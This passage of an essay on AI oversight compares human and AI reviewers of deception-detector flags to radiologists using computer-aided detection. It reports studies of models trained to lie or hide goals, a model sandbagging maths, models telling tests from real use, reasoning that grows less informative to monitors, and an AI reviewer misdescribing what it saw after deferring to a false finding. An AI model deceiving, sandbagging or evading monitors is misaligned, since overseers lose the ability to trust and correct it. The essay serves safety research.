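The comparison can work even though mammograms and transcripts look different, because the two jobs are similar. In both, a tired person searches for something rare with the help of a machine that raises many false flags but seems to pick up things the person would miss. People in other monitoring jobs make similar errors. Roy and colleagues trace the term "automation bias" to work by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues in the late 1990s on pilots in highly automated cockpits. That work already divided the bias into omission and commission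 errors.

Later reviews that Roy and colleagues cite found that automation bias is common among doctors who use decision-support software. It occurs even when people have only one task, and it increases as the machine's output becomes harder to verify. In a 2021 experiment led by Susanne Gaube, wrong advice made clinicians less accurate whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human expert.

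Pilots and doctors don't review transcripts, so this evidence is indirect. But both groups make this error, so it probably doesn't depend on anything specific to X-rays. Its link with verification is a bad sign for reviewers of model internals, who have less to check a flag against than radiologists do.

### No biopsy for an intention

Radiologists can check most mammogram readings against a biopsy or a year or two of follow-up, but researchers have no comparable way to establish whether a model intended to deceive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have the examples needed to test a deception detector, because they can't confidently label a model's behaviour as deceptive or honest.

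The three Google DeepMind researchers are concerned with strategic deception, which means systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. Much deception is simpler. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden, may only have learned that whining opens the door. To find out whether it is trying to mislead its owner, we would have to see what it does when the owner is clearly sceptical. A model could also make a false statement as a learned reflex, without trying to mislead anyone.

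A model's false statement could also be fiction. One honesty test casts the model as a Secret Service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, but it surrounded this claim with stage directions such as "I snap to attention". The test counts this as dishonest, though the model may have been writing a story. In another experiment, Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini was so hard to talk out of this that they think the instruction had changed what the model believed, which would make its false statements about itself sincere.

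In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute tried to build better examples. They trained 13 models to hide something and kept only answers in which the written reasoning showed that the model knew the truth. One model believed that the user was a woman and denied it when asked, but used feminine endings when translating the user's sentences into French.

Cooney and colleagues tested three detectors that don't read the model's written reasoning, two of them probes. On models that had only been told to lie, the detectors' median balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity, where 0.5 is guessing) was between 0.81 and 0.85. On models trained to lie, it was between 0.50 and 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had used that same reasoning to choose the cases.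 They acknowledge that the approach is circular, because showing that a model believes something other than what it says is already a form of lie detection.

*Telling FIBS* reports more encouraging results. It tests only whether a model states something it believes to be false, regardless of intent. In one test, two models gave the same denial of having a hidden goal, but only one was lying. A reader could not have identified the lie from the text, but a probe distinguished the two denials almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.99.

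A pathologist doesn't reconsider a biopsy because it disagrees with the mammogram, but researchers may doubt a label when a probe disagrees with it. Across eight models with hidden goals, the probes scored above 0.90 on five and did worst, at 0.63, on a model trained to underperform in mathematics. The researchers concluded that this model probably didn't believe it had the goal when it denied it, so the probe was working and the label was doubtful. They may be right, since the score rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the model underperforming.

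The radiology record is too optimistic a guide to flags about a model's motives. Radiologists can learn from the outcomes of their recalls, and researchers could measure CAD's effects only because they eventually knew which women had cancer. A reviewer who clears a model of scheming may never find out whether she was right, and researchers studying her decisions may not find out either.

When a flag concerns something a model did, such as counting a receipt twice, a reviewer can confirm it in minutes, whereas an interval cancer can take years to appear. Radiology's experience may therefore be too pessimistic a guide to these flags. A company mainly concerned with preventing harm could have its reviewers judge what the model did and leave the question of why to researchers.

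Researchers can rerun a model with one circumstance changed, which radiologists cannot do with a tumour. Suppose the model stopped counting the receipt twice when told that an accountant would check every line. That would suggest it had expected nobody to look, although the warning might instead have made it more careful. Changing the prompt can also change what the model believes, as Gemini's conviction that it was Qwen shows, so a second run is weaker evidence than a biopsy.

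### A scan that nobody can read

A radiologist who doubts a mark can judge it by looking at the same image the software analysed, but a reviewer who doubts a flag can't look at several thousand activations and see deception in them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that even the output of earlier tools, such as sparse autoencoders, needs careful interpretation by trained researchers. The reviewer therefore relies on the transcript, which is a different record of the same event.

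Written descriptions of Claude's activations sometimes disagree with what Claude writes. In one test of whether Claude would do something destructive while programming, the descriptions suggested 16% of the time that it suspected a test, although it never wrote that it did. The figure was 26% on a widely used set of programming problems and below 1% in real conversations. This difference between tests and real conversations suggests that the descriptions pick up something real. But they are sometimes wrong, and nothing in any single transcript could confirm them.

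Suppose that 20 of 1,000 flagged transcripts contain misconduct, and that it is visible in the text of 15 of those 20. A reviewer who dismisses every flag on an innocent-looking transcript will be right 980 times out of 985, but she will miss all five cases that only the internals could have revealed.

Trying harder won't help her, because the five bad transcripts look just like the other 980 on the page. She needs a second source of evidence. If another detector flagged 80% of bad transcripts and 1% of harmless ones, and its errors were unrelated to the first detector's, it would flag four of the five along with about ten harmless ones. Two detectors that read the same activations will probably share some errors, so the gain would be smaller.

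Radiology's experience is clearly too optimistic a guide to how often reviewers will accept correct flags for misconduct that doesn't show in the text. The radiologists in Nishikawa's study accepted only 29% of the useful marks, even though they could examine each marked place. Reviewers may well accept fewer when the text doesn't show the misconduct. The team in the sandbagging game, for example, dismissed the probes' correct warning about Cedar.

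The transcript may also become a weaker check. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less informative to monitors than its predecessor's. If misconduct were visible in only 10 of the 20 bad transcripts instead of 15, the reviewer in the example would miss ten cases instead of five. Detectors that read internals would then be more valuable, but people would be less able to check the detectors' flags.

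### Probes that learn the wording

Breast cancers look broadly alike from one hospital to the next, so a detector trained on past cases has a fair chance of detecting new ones. But misconduct by a model, or by the people using it, can take a form that no one has collected examples of. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested how probes for harmful requests perform on unfamiliar data in *False Sense of Security*.

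Researchers trained each probe on ordinary instructions and one collection of harmful requests. The probes correctly classified more than 98% of new examples from the same collections, but caught between 0% and 43% of harmful requests from two other collections. A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well on the original collections, which suggested that the probes had learned little more than wording.

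Wang and colleagues made harmful requests harmless but kept their phrasing, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified between 63% and 92% of them as harmful. When the researchers also changed the phrasing, the probes correctly classified at least 83% as harmless. The probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of a separate set of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. The language models correctly identified nearly all the harmful requests when asked directly, so the probes failed to use information the models could work out.

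The training data is probably part of the cause. Ordinary instructions and harmful requests differ so much in style that a probe could tell them apart without learning anything deeper. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on harmless and harmful questions that shared the same alarming words. These probes beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC on questions of the same kind, and by 0.03 to 0.20 on prompts from other sources. They still flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

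Other researchers have had some success with unfamiliar data. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added an instruction to classify the request and read the activations at the end of that instruction. This raised AUROC on unfamiliar kinds of attack by up to about 0.04. Asking the model to choose between "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking it to choose between "malicious" and "benign", and they don't claim that their probe reads harmfulness itself. *Telling FIBS* used far more varied training data, with 163,016 transcripts from 28 groups of sources, and its probes were still improving at detecting sabotage as the researchers added more data.

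The probes that Wang's team tested judged users' requests, so their failure rates don't apply directly to probes for a model's own deception. If deception probes share the weakness, misses may be a bigger problem than false flags, since any programmer can see that killing a process hurts nobody. The ImageChecker marked 94% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but a probe with an equally good test score could catch almost none of a new kind of misconduct. The comparison with radiology is therefore too optimistic unless the company has tested its probe on kinds of misconduct absent from the training data.

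### Models that change

Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so what a company sees under monitoring may not be typical, whereas screening doesn't change how a tumour behaves. Companies also retrain their models, which changes the activations that a probe reads.

Probes can keep working after a model is retrained. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models, which had learned only to predict text, and applied them unchanged to two later versions of each. Across two sets of prompts, AUROC fell by at most 0.015 and sometimes rose, even though the direction in activation space that separates harmful from harmless requests had turned by 17 to 35 degrees.

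Geometry explains part of this. A probe measures activations along one fixed direction. If the difference between harmful and harmless requests rotates away from that direction by θ and nothing else changes, the probe still measures cos θ of that difference. At 30 degrees that is 87%, which is often enough to separate the two groups. In the four later models trained on another model's reasoning, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, so other changes must have helped.

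*Represented but misread* (2026) also found that probes reading activations from the text itself lost little accuracy after later training. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), however, the score of a probe left unchanged fell from 0.864 to 0.714 as a model learned to program through trial and reward. Refitting the probe at each stage recovered only about half the loss, for a final score of 0.792. The studies probed for different properties, which may explain why their results differ. Either way, a company would have to re-test its threshold after an update.

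Retraining has an advantage that screening lacks. Finding a cancer helps one woman, whereas finding one bad transcript can expose a fault that affects thousands of others, as the "guilt and shame" flag did when it led Anthropic to a broken training task. If a model misbehaves in the same way in 50 transcripts, and reviewers have only a 10% chance of recognising each one, the chance that they recognise at least one is:

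1 − 0.9⁵⁰ = 99.5%

The formula assumes that misses are independent, but reviewers who misunderstand one transcript will probably misunderstand similar ones. It also doesn't help with a single disastrous act. For faults that recur, though, radiology's miss rates make the outlook seem worse than it is.

### When the reviewer is another AI

Many flags go first to another model, such as the Claude models that filter Anthropic's clusters. Radiology's evidence covers only human reviewers, but a pilot study by Roy and colleagues in August 2026 gives some idea of whether AI reviewers also defer to a wrong finding.

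The table gives the results for all four Claude models, which received a false finding after answering a question about a medical image. It counts only cases in which the first answer was right:

| Correct answers abandoned | Finding from a tool | Finding attributed to a radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
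| Claude Opus 5 | 1 of 13 | 10 of 13 |

The low numbers in the tool column are weak evidence that the models can resist false findings. Sonnet 5 never consulted the tool in seven of its 15 cases, so it saw the false finding in only eight, and it gave way in three of those. Opus 5 gave the same answer in 16 of 18 cases whether the tool's finding was true or false. This suggests that it mostly ignored the tool, which would protect it from false findings but also keep it from benefiting from correct ones.

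Telling Haiku to check the tool's findings against the image reduced its errors from 15 to 9, though with so few cases the improvement could be chance. Opus 5 gave a misleading explanation. It first wrote that both sides of the diaphragm had their normal domed shape, but after reading the supposed radiologist's opinion, it reported that the dome was lost, as if it had seen this in the image.

The study used one company's models and at most 18 cases for each, so the exact rates mean little. It is still reasonable to expect that AI reviewers can make errors of commission, though how often may depend on how the flag reaches them. A line in the prompt saying a detector has found deception might affect them more like the radiologist's sentence than like the tool's output, but nobody appears to have tested this. The study also didn't test errors of omission.

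An AI reviewer doesn't get bored after a thousand harmless transcripts, so fatigue may cause fewer misses than the radiology record suggests. But a second opinion will help less than it does in radiology, because two radiologists often miss different cancers, while two copies of one model will tend to miss the same misconduct.

AI reviewers are also much easier to study. A company could give an AI reviewer the same 10,000 transcripts with and without flags and have the results the next day, whereas Taib's ten readers needed six weeks between readings of 60 mammograms. The company would still need transcripts for which someone knows the right answer.
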